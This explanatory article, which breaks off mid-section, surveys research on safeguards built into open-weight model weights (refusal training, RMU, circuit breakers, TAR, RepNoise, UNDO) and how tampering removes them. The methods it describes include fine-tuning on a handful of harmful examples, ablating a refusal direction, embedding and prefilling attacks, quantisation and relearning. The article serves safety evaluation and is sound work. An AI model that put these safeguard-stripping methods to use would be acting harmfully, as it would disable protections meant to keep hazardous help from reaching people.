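# Safeguards That Pass Some Tampering Tests and Fail Others

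## Safeguards inside model weights and how tampering tests try them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to a prompt. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are families of open-weight language models. Developers usually train a safeguard into such a model, which is a property that prevents harmful use, such as declining dangerous requests or lacking certain knowledge.

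Anyone who has the weights can also try to remove the safeguard. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines tampering as changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt), rather than only changing the prompt. Researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards meant to survive tampering. Several held in their developers' own tests but failed when other people changed something about the test. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to around several hundred training steps. This comparison is rough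 because one step usually processes a batch of several examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses the estimate of several hundred steps.

### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A company that serves a closed model over the internet can filter prompts and answers, have staff look for patterns of abuse, suspend customers, or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

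Almost none of this carries over to open weights. A filter that ships with the model is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it off; Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The developer can't monitor use because the model runs on someone else's machine. Access rules work only until the first copy gets out, and a developer has no reliable way to recall copies. People download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. The remaining risk then depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others.

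### Three kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is the most common safeguard inside model weights. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines such requests by default. This changes how the model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

Unlearning targets a model's hazardous knowledge. The developer trains a finished model further to disrupt its processing of text on a hazardous subject while leaving its processing of other text nearly unchanged. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, mainly for closed models, and acknowledged that it does not stop people from retraining the knowledge into an open model.

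A developer can also leave the knowledge out from the start by filtering hazardous documents from the training data. The main argument for filtering is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and researchers have found that knowledge hard to remove afterwards. The drawback is that the developer must decide what to exclude before an expensive training run and may discover a mistake only at the end.

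These differences suggest that an attacker has to supply more to defeat filtering than to defeat refusal training. A demonstration of compliance may be enough to overcome refusal training, since the model's weights already contain the knowledge. An attacker facing a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge. Unlearning could fall anywhere in between, depending on whether the training erased the knowledge or only made it hard to reach.

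### How training moves the weights

Most tampering tests use the same procedure that built the safeguard, so a little of its mechanics is needed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. To train it on a set of requests x with desired answers y, one defines a loss, a number that is large when the model finds the desired answers unlikely:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

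Here θ stands for all the weights together. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

One such update is a training step. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move in each step. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, while one that is too high makes the updates overshoot and can wreck abilities the training wasn't meant to change. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the data. The random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, determines the order of the examples and therefore which batch each one falls in. As a result, two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different weights.

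Gradient descent does not protect a safeguard. An attacker who wants compliant answers can use them as training targets and continue training from the released checkpoint, the saved version of the weights. A durable safeguard has to make that training slow or unproductive, even with learning rates, batches and seeds that the defender did not choose.

### The kinds of test

The mildest test changes only the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Users of closed models can do this too, with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore not evidence that a safeguard can withstand tampering.

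Fine-tuning, or further training of a released model, is the form of tampering that researchers have studied most. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model runs on W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with a 1,000 by 10 matrix B and a 10 by 1,000 matrix A adjusts 20,000. Because LoRA can make only some of the changes that full fine-tuning can, a test result for one does not automatically hold for the other.

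Testers also fine-tune models on harmless data, to imitate a customer who only wants a better chatbot for schools. The customer doesn't intend to remove any safeguards, but fine-tuning still changes the model's weights.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) did much to prompt the search for sturdier safeguards by testing fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with extensive refusal training, for five gradient steps on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave it 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share with the worst possible rating rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and with fifty training examples it reached 80.3%. Ten examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, for under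 $0.20. A single pass over an ordinary, harmless instruction dataset did less damage, raising Llama's rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. In further runs, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. The researchers concluded that refusal training of that period made relatively surface-level changes to a model.

Other forms of tampering need no training. Pruning a model (deleting some of its weights), quantising it (storing the weights with less precision) or merging it with another model can each impair safety. One can also leave the stored weights unchanged and alter the activations while the model runs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing once a single direction was removed from their activations.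 *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, finds a distinct direction for each, and reports that some refusal behaviour remains after such a removal. A model that withstands the removal of one direction has therefore been shown to resist only that edit, and a different edit might weaken its refusals more.

According to Casper and colleagues, research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, and nobody has yet studied pruning, merging, quantisation and similar changes as deliberate attacks on safeguards designed to resist tampering.

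### What the scores measure

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing scores 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions; later papers use 3,668. To avoid publishing weapons instructions, Li and colleagues limited the questions to knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms a component of the truly hazardous material. To check this proxy, they compared two models' scores on the public biology questions with their scores on 122 biology questions too sensitive to release. The scores were about the same, both before and after unlearning.

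A model that scores near 25% on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Low scores after unlearning deserve some suspicion, because Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) observed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that WMDP accuracy is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has actually lost the knowledge.

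WMDP is also a poor test of refusal. The standard scoring takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most likely as its answer, so the model cannot decline. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) presents evidence from the internals of two models that this format itself suppresses refusal. A model can therefore score high on WMDP even when its refusal training is intact.

Willingness needs a different instrument. The simplest is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers after an attack. Its weakness is the word "answers", since many researchers counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4, for a jailbreak that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent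 text. Their own benchmark has 313 harmful prompts and scores each reply from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. A language model rates the other two terms from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales those ratings to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with nothing useful in it. A reply that complies, with a rescaled specificity of 0.25 and convincingness of 0.5, scores about 0.38. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01. The same researchers found that the phrase search overstates harmfulness partly because jailbreaks that get past refusal also tend to make the model less capable.

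The remaining quantity is utility, or capability on ordinary tasks. It is usually measured with MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. Each question has four options, so guessing again gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert level at about 90%. The harder *MMLU-Pro* (2024) has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10%. Both benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning in exam form, and a model could keep its score while becoming worse at conversation, so some papers also test dialogue.

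Utility matters because a model that doesn't need to be useful is easy to make safe. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting a model with noise. Such a model would score at chance on WMDP, and no practical amount of fine-tuning would restore the hazardous knowledge, but it would also score at chance on everything else. Testers therefore need to compare the safeguarded model with the original to see how much capability the safeguard removed.

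Tampering tests need a second comparison after the attack, to check that the attacker still has a working model. In *TamperBench*, a common test suite for tamper resistance, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the fine-tuning run that would make Qwen3-8B score as harmful as possible. With no limit on the damage to the model, the search selected one whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. That model looks dangerous on StrongREJECT but may be of little practical help. TamperBench therefore counts only attacks that reduce the model's original MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. The limit is a judgement call, as its designers concede, because an attacker with one narrow purpose might accept a larger loss.

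### A definition of tamper resistance

With a safety score and a utility score in hand, one can say what tamper resistance is. Tamirisa and colleagues, whose safeguard TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if its safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. Written as a worst case, that becomes:

R(θ) = min S(a(θ)), over all attacks a in A with cost(a) ≤ B and U(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(θ)

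The symbol θ now denotes the safeguarded model and a(θ) the model after attack a. S is the safety score, for instance one minus the StrongREJECT score, and U is utility. A is the set of attacks under consideration, B the attacker's budget, and δ the share of utility that the attacker may sacrifice (0.1 in TamperBench). R is the lowest safety score that any permitted attack can reach. By this formula alone, the noise model would still get a perfect score, because its utility is already as low as it can be. The developer must therefore show separately that U(θ) is close to the model's utility before the safeguard was added.

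A and B make up most of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do, know and spend. A claim that leaves either one out is empty, because fine-tuning can undo any safeguard with enough data and steps, and an attacker with the resources to pretrain a model could build one that never had a safeguard. Qi and colleagues (2024) compare a sound claim to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe holds for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. The unit of B also matters. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps, which sound like a serious obstacle, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

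Using the minimum rather than an average has large consequences. Suppose testers try ten attacks on two safeguards, P and Q. All ten attacks are within budget and leave utility intact, and a safety score of 1 means the model gives no harmful help.

| | Safeguard P | Safeguard Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score after each of the first nine attacks | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Score after the tenth attack | 0.05 | 0.60 |
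| Average | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.60 |

P is clearly better on the average but has nearly failed on the minimum, because an attacker who finds the tenth attack gets past it almost completely. The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. Adding ten more weak attacks that leave P at 0.95 raises its average to about 0.91, while the minimum stays at 0.05. Adding attacks can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the lowest score in any real test is an upper limit on R, and the true value may be worse. Each random seed counts as a separate member of A, because an attacker can run one attack five times and keep the most harmful result.

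Averages are useful for judging whether an ordinary customer is likely to damage a safeguard by accident. They also give some idea of how long an attacker would have to search, which is why Hossain and colleagues report an average over malicious attacks beside the worst case. Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with earlier safeguards using an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Such an average can show progress, but it cannot rule out a case like P.

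For deliberate misuse, the minimum is the better guide because one successful attack is enough. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguard and publish the altered weights for people who could never have done it themselves to download. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

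## Unlearning and circuit breakers, which resist prompts but not fine-tuning

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and circuit breakers, two safeguards from 2024, resist jailbreaks well. RMU scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, and circuit breakers do something similar to the activations that lead to a harmful reply. Neither method trains the model to withstand later fine-tuning, and when other researchers fine-tuned the protected models, most of the protection disappeared.

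### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new set of activations. RMU acts on one chosen layer and uses two collections of text: a forget set of hazardous documents and a retain set of ordinary ones. Let a(x) be the activations that text x produces at that layer in the original model, and a′(x) the activations in the model under training. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the two parts of the loss:

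forget loss = ‖a′(x) − c·u‖², for x in the forget set

retain loss = ‖a′(x) − a(x)‖², for x in the retain set

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c is a large number, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two sets of activations. Training minimises the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss. The forget loss pushes the activations for all hazardous documents towards the same meaningless point, c·u, whatever the documents are about. The later layers then receive almost no information about the content, and the model answers WMDP questions at close to chance. The retain loss penalises changes to the activations for ordinary text, which preserves the model's other abilities.

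*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that after this training, a single word typical of the forget set can make the model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. The paper compares these words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The comparison fits because the losses reward the model for detecting hazardous text and scrambling its activations in response, and neither loss requires removing the underlying knowledge.

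The first evidence on robustness looked good. One version of the paper by Li and colleagues describes CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes activations towards those of a self-described novice instead of a random direction. CUT lowered the WMDP biology score of Yi-34B, a Chinese open-weight model, from 76.3% to 30.9%, while MMLU fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues then attacked the model on only two prompts with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automatic search for prompt wordings that uses the model's own gradients. GCG extracted the right answers from the original model in fewer than 50 search steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

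Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT had done more than mask the knowledge. That inference was weak because a failed probe shows only that the answer is absent from the scrambled activations, and the weights might still be able to compute it once the scrambling stops.

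### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, started from the observation that countless prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model always has to produce that answer through its internal activations. They therefore targeted the activations behind the answer. Their method, representation rerouting, uses a set of harmful replies and a retain set of ordinary conversations and refusals. With a and a′ as before, its losses are:

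rerouting loss = max(0, a(x)·a′(x) / (‖a(x)‖ ‖a′(x)‖)), for x among the harmful replies

retain loss = ‖a(x) − a′(x)‖, for x in the retain set

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. Suppose the original activations for a harmful reply are (3, 4). If training doubles them to (6, 8), the direction is unchanged and the loss is 1. If training turns them to (4, −3), at a right angle to the original, the loss is 0. RMU moves the activations for all hazardous text to one fixed point, and the developer has to tune how far away that point is. Rerouting doesn't need a fixed target, because any direction unrelated to the original will do. In practice, a rerouted model that starts a harmful reply soon produces incoherent text.

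Zou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The average success rate across nine attacks and a run without any attack fell from 38.1% for the ordinary refusal-trained model to 3.8%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00.

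Zou and colleagues' tests included no fine-tuning, but two of the nine attacks altered the model's internals. One of them changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each piece of text before processing it. An attacker can set these to values that no typed prompt would produce. Zou and colleagues called this threat model unrealistically strong and reported a success rate of 9.6%. It is quite realistic for an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can change the embeddings. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached a 100% success rate, so circuit breakers had already failed against one kind of tampering that involves no training.

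### What fine-tuning did to both

All the losses above apply only to the weights that the developer releases. Someone who only writes prompts has to work with those weights, but fine-tuning changes them, and neither RMU nor rerouting includes a loss term for how the model should behave after even a small change.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared earlier safeguards with their own method, TAR. They applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with a version of LLMU, an older unlearning method that trains a model to predict hazardous text badly. They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity ones, usually for 500 steps. The table shows WMDP accuracy, with post-attack scores averaged over all attacks.

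| Subject | No safeguard | RMU before | RMU after | LLMU before | LLMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 27.6% | 41.3% |

In biology, RMU had lowered the score by 39.3 percentage points, and fine-tuning restored 33.7 of them on average, or about 86%. For LLMU, it restored about 77% of the reduction. These averages understate how much a successful attack recovers, because they include a few attacks that failed. In a separate run against LLMU, the attacker's loss fell to the level associated with recovered WMDP performance in under 20 steps. TAR averaged 35.2% on biology after the same attacks, although it had also reduced the model's general ability much more.

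Circuit breakers did no better in the refusal test. Before tampering, the model with circuit breakers answered 1.4% of harmful requests in HarmBench, against 14.7% for the model with ordinary refusal training. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average rates were 84.8% and 72.5%, respectively. With only five attacks on one model of each kind, the 12-point gap may not mean that circuit breakers make a model easier to fine-tune, but the circuit-breaker model's low rate before tampering did not predict a low rate afterwards.

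Tamirisa and colleagues were presenting a competing method, which looks better when the baselines do badly. But Zou, Phan and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the papers on WMDP, circuit breakers and TAR, so some of the people reporting these failures had helped design the safeguards that failed. Che, Casper and colleagues soon tested a wider range of methods and got similar results.

### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

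*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* used Llama-3-8B-Instruct throughout. The researchers trained it to unlearn hazardous biology with eight methods and saved eight checkpoints of each. With a public TAR model this made 65 models. They attacked each one in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt: GCG, three other automatic searches, and a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The other six were tampering:

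- changing the embeddings
- changing activations at a later layer
- pruning
- LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text
- LoRA fine-tuning aimed at the lost knowledge
- full fine-tuning aimed at the lost knowledge

To compare the methods before any attack, they defined an unlearning score:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the WMDP biology accuracies before and after unlearning, and U and U′ are the corresponding weighted averages of three utility tests, with half the weight on conversation. A model scores 1 if its WMDP accuracy falls to chance and it loses no utility. Circuit breakers, used here as an unlearning method, lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility by 0.01, for a score of 0.43 / 0.45, or about 0.96. The next table shows the best checkpoint of each method, with WMDP biology accuracy in per cent.

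| Method | What the training does | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Pushes activations towards a random direction | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | Adds simulated attacks on the activations to RMU | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
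| RepNoise | Makes harmful activations resemble random noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breakers | Turns activations away from their original direction | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes directions on which hazardous answers depend | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

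Circuit breakers had the best unlearning score, and the strongest prompt attack recovered only two points, but tampering recovered 40. ELM, which had nearly as good an unlearning score, returned to the original model's level after tampering. Only TAR stayed low, but it had largely lost the ability to hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench compared with 7.8 for the original model. The researchers therefore found its resistance unremarkable.

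A single gradient step of fine-tuning raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper describes all its fine-tuning runs as taking at most 16 steps, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. This discrepancy doesn't affect the one-step result.

No tester can run every attack, so the same paper measures how well success under one attack predicts success under another. Three common factors accounted for 89% of the variation in results across all 65 models, which means the attacks overlap a good deal. However, the largest factor separated the two fine-tuning attacks aimed at the lost knowledge from all the others. Results from prompt attacks correlated closely with one another, at between 0.78 and 0.97, but less closely with results from tampering. Running five different prompt attacks may therefore reveal little more than running one.

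Fine-tuning results predicted prompt results better than the reverse. The stronger of the two targeted fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then ran a prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. How well milder tampering, such as pruning or harmless fine-tuning, worked on a model also correlated with how well prompts worked on it, including the Institute's secret attack. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict the worst prompt result, including tampering attacks among the four improved the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

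A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what some unknown jailbreak might achieve, while a prompt test gives very little assurance about fine-tuning. The exact figures are less reliable because the 65 models come from eight methods and one base model, and checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other. Success on WMDP also did not strongly predict scores on a different biology test from the Institute. The researchers repeated the exercise with nine models, testing refusals instead of unlearning. Tampering worked on every safety-trained model, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. A commercial multi-turn jailbreak also did well against these models, so even their resistance to prompts had limits.

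### Hidden or removed

A model that regains hazardous knowledge after training on hazardous text may have learned it again, since the attacker's data contain some of that knowledge. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that unlearning had left the knowledge in place. Showing that requires an attack that recovers knowledge absent from the attacker's data.

Deeb and Roger (2024) built such a test, which they summarise in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. They divided facts into two groups so that learning one group would not help a model guess the other. For example, one person's date of birth reveals nothing about a stranger's. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on the first group and tested it on the second. Any unusually high accuracy on the second group must come from knowledge that survived in the weights. No unlearning technique they tried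 came close to halving the accuracy on that group. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites their recovery rates as above 88%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data supports the same conclusion. The single gradient step in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* used biology papers the researchers classed as non-hazardous. Such papers overlap somewhat with WMDP's questions, but one step on a few dozen texts can hardly teach a model enough biology to gain 25 points. Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of attack under the name "benign relearning". *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that even data from unrelated tasks can undo unlearning.

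Some edits restore knowledge without training. Łucki and colleagues (2024) collected several attacks on unlearned models, including fine-tuning and a stronger version of GCG, since ordinary GCG had reportedly failed against RMU. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another of these attacks. The attacker compares the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text, then removes the difference while the unlearned model runs. If RMU works by adding a large shift in one direction, removing that shift should largely undo it.

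*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, tested a similar removal on six unlearning methods. RMU and a variant of it regained substantial WMDP biology accuracy. NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to disfavour hazardous answers, regained 64% of the accuracy it had lost. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the recovery. GradDiff and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery. This is only weak evidence that GradDiff is robust, because it went from 25% to 67% under the tampering attacks in the table above.

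Lowering a model's numerical precision can also bring back unlearned knowledge. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning can fail under quantisation, which people routinely use to fit a large model on a small machine. Quantisation rounds the weights, which may explain the failure. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.41 to 0.43 and the compressed model stores weights only to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. Methods that try to preserve utility have good reason to keep their changes small, which makes rounding more likely to erase them. Rounding adds no knowledge of biology, so any that reappears must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

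The evidence suggests that the unlearning methods of 2024 hide knowledge rather than remove it. An attacker needs to supply little more to recover that knowledge than to undo refusal training. It is less clear why the knowledge comes back so easily, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* still calls the mechanism poorly understood.

### Newer attempts to make unlearning last

One answer is to make the area around the released weights safe as well. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights suffice to reverse the unlearning. Fan and colleagues (2025) adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique, to look for a flatter place. In outline the developer solves:

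min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + ε) + λ · retain loss(θ) ]

The inner maximization finds the small change ε to the weights that best revives the knowledge, and the outer minimization trains the model to stay safe despite that change. λ sets how much ordinary ability counts in the objective. Training covers only changes up to size ρ, so the guarantee doesn't extend to fine-tuning that moves the weights further.

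Experiments are consistent with this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compared methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning, and found that sharpness-aware training weakened considerably under the stronger attacks. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) found similar limits after removing deceptive behaviour from two reasoning models, using an added training term that anticipates relearning. After ten relearning examples, one model, QwQ, still showed the behaviour in only about 4% of test cases, but after twenty-five the rate was above 83%. The other model, R1, held up better, at around 24% in one run.

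The choice of relearning data can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) took models that had unlearned invented facts and fine-tuned them on the forgotten material, ordinary material, or both. Training on both recovered the most forgotten content for every unlearning method. Some models looked robust after training on ordinary material alone but returned most of the forgotten content once the training data included some of it. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore expose hidden knowledge, but it is one of the easier tests to pass. Prompt attacks are even easier to withstand, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, also found relearning substantially more aggressive than prompts.

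Lee and colleagues took a more radical approach by moving the model's behaviour into different weights. They first experimented with small models of 100 million parameters, training one on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. They trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to copy the oracle until their outputs almost matched.

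Neither student knew Korean, judging by their outputs. But when the researchers trained both on Korean text, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster. The student with random starting weights was about as slow as the oracle. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the forbidden skills, had the same result. So a model whose answers suggest perfect unlearning can still relearn the skill quickly. This is the most direct explanation of why tests by prompt mislead, since they examine only outputs.

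A developer who needs to unlearn something has no oracle, meaning a model that never saw the data, to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress a skill, then distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not most of the suppressed skill. In some cases it relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. The result depended on the quality of the teacher. RMU had separated the arithmetic skills poorly, and distillation improved its resistance to relearning less than it did for other methods.

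Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights only partly. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0, which leaves the suppressed model unchanged, to 1, which discards it completely. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made the model more resistant but required more computation to repair it. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires labels for all of it. For a large commercial model, though, even 60% of the original training run would be very expensive.

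The results on WMDP are more modest. Lee and colleagues applied a weaker setting of UNDO (α = 0.25) to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and attacked it in seven ways. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods balanced resistance and ability about as well, so UNDO lost the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They expect a developer with more computing power to do better, but did not test this.

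## RepNoise, whose result changed with the order of the training data

RMU and circuit breakers scramble a model's activations, but neither is designed to withstand retraining. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise for that case. The method assumes that an attacker has the weights and will fine-tune them on harmful questions with compliant answers, and that the developer can no longer intervene. It is meant to make the attack require more training steps than the attacker can run. The defended model should also keep its ordinary abilities, resist fine-tuning on harmful examples that the developer never saw, and remain trainable on harmless tasks.

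*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RepNoise as changing the objective from keeping the model's outputs safe to eliminating information about harmful tasks from its activations.

### Three terms and a bet on depth

RepNoise trains the model on a loss with three parts:

loss = stability loss + α · noise loss − β · ascent loss

The stability loss is the ordinary training loss on safe replies, including refusals, and keeps the model usable. The ascent loss is the ordinary loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases this loss, so the model assigns those answers less and less probability. In practice, Rosati and colleagues use its logarithm, since the raw value can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms. The noise loss measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from random noise drawn from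 a normal distribution. The numbers α and β weight the last two terms.

RepNoise computes the noise and ascent terms at every layer, whereas RMU works on one layer. The developer pairs each harmful question with a harmful answer and a safe one, and leaves the question out of the noise and ascent terms so that the model can still process what it is refusing.

The case for noise rests on mutual information, written I(X;Z), which measures how much one learns about X by seeing Z. Let X be a harmful text, Z the activations it produces at some layer, and Y the model's output. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so:

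I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

If every harmful text produced the same random noise, I(X;Z) would be zero. The later layers then could not distinguish one harmful text from another or predict how any of them continues.

This inequality describes the released weights, but fine-tuning changes the weights that turn X into Z. To account for this, Rosati and colleagues adapt an earlier model of how likely training is to get from one set of weights to another. They argue that training is least likely to reach the harmful target from the starting weights with the lowest I(X;Z). Their derivation drops two terms from the earlier model, and they concede that one of these could change the probability a lot. It also doesn't give the number of steps an attacker would need.

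So the method partly assumes that damage spread through the whole network takes longer to repair than damage near the output. One experiment supports this. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence training, the model had no resistance. Keeping layers 20 to 31 fixed made almost no difference.

### The original result and its warnings

The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, then had a classifier score its answers to harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any attack, both the undefended model and the RepNoise model scored 0.05. The table shows the average scores afterwards.

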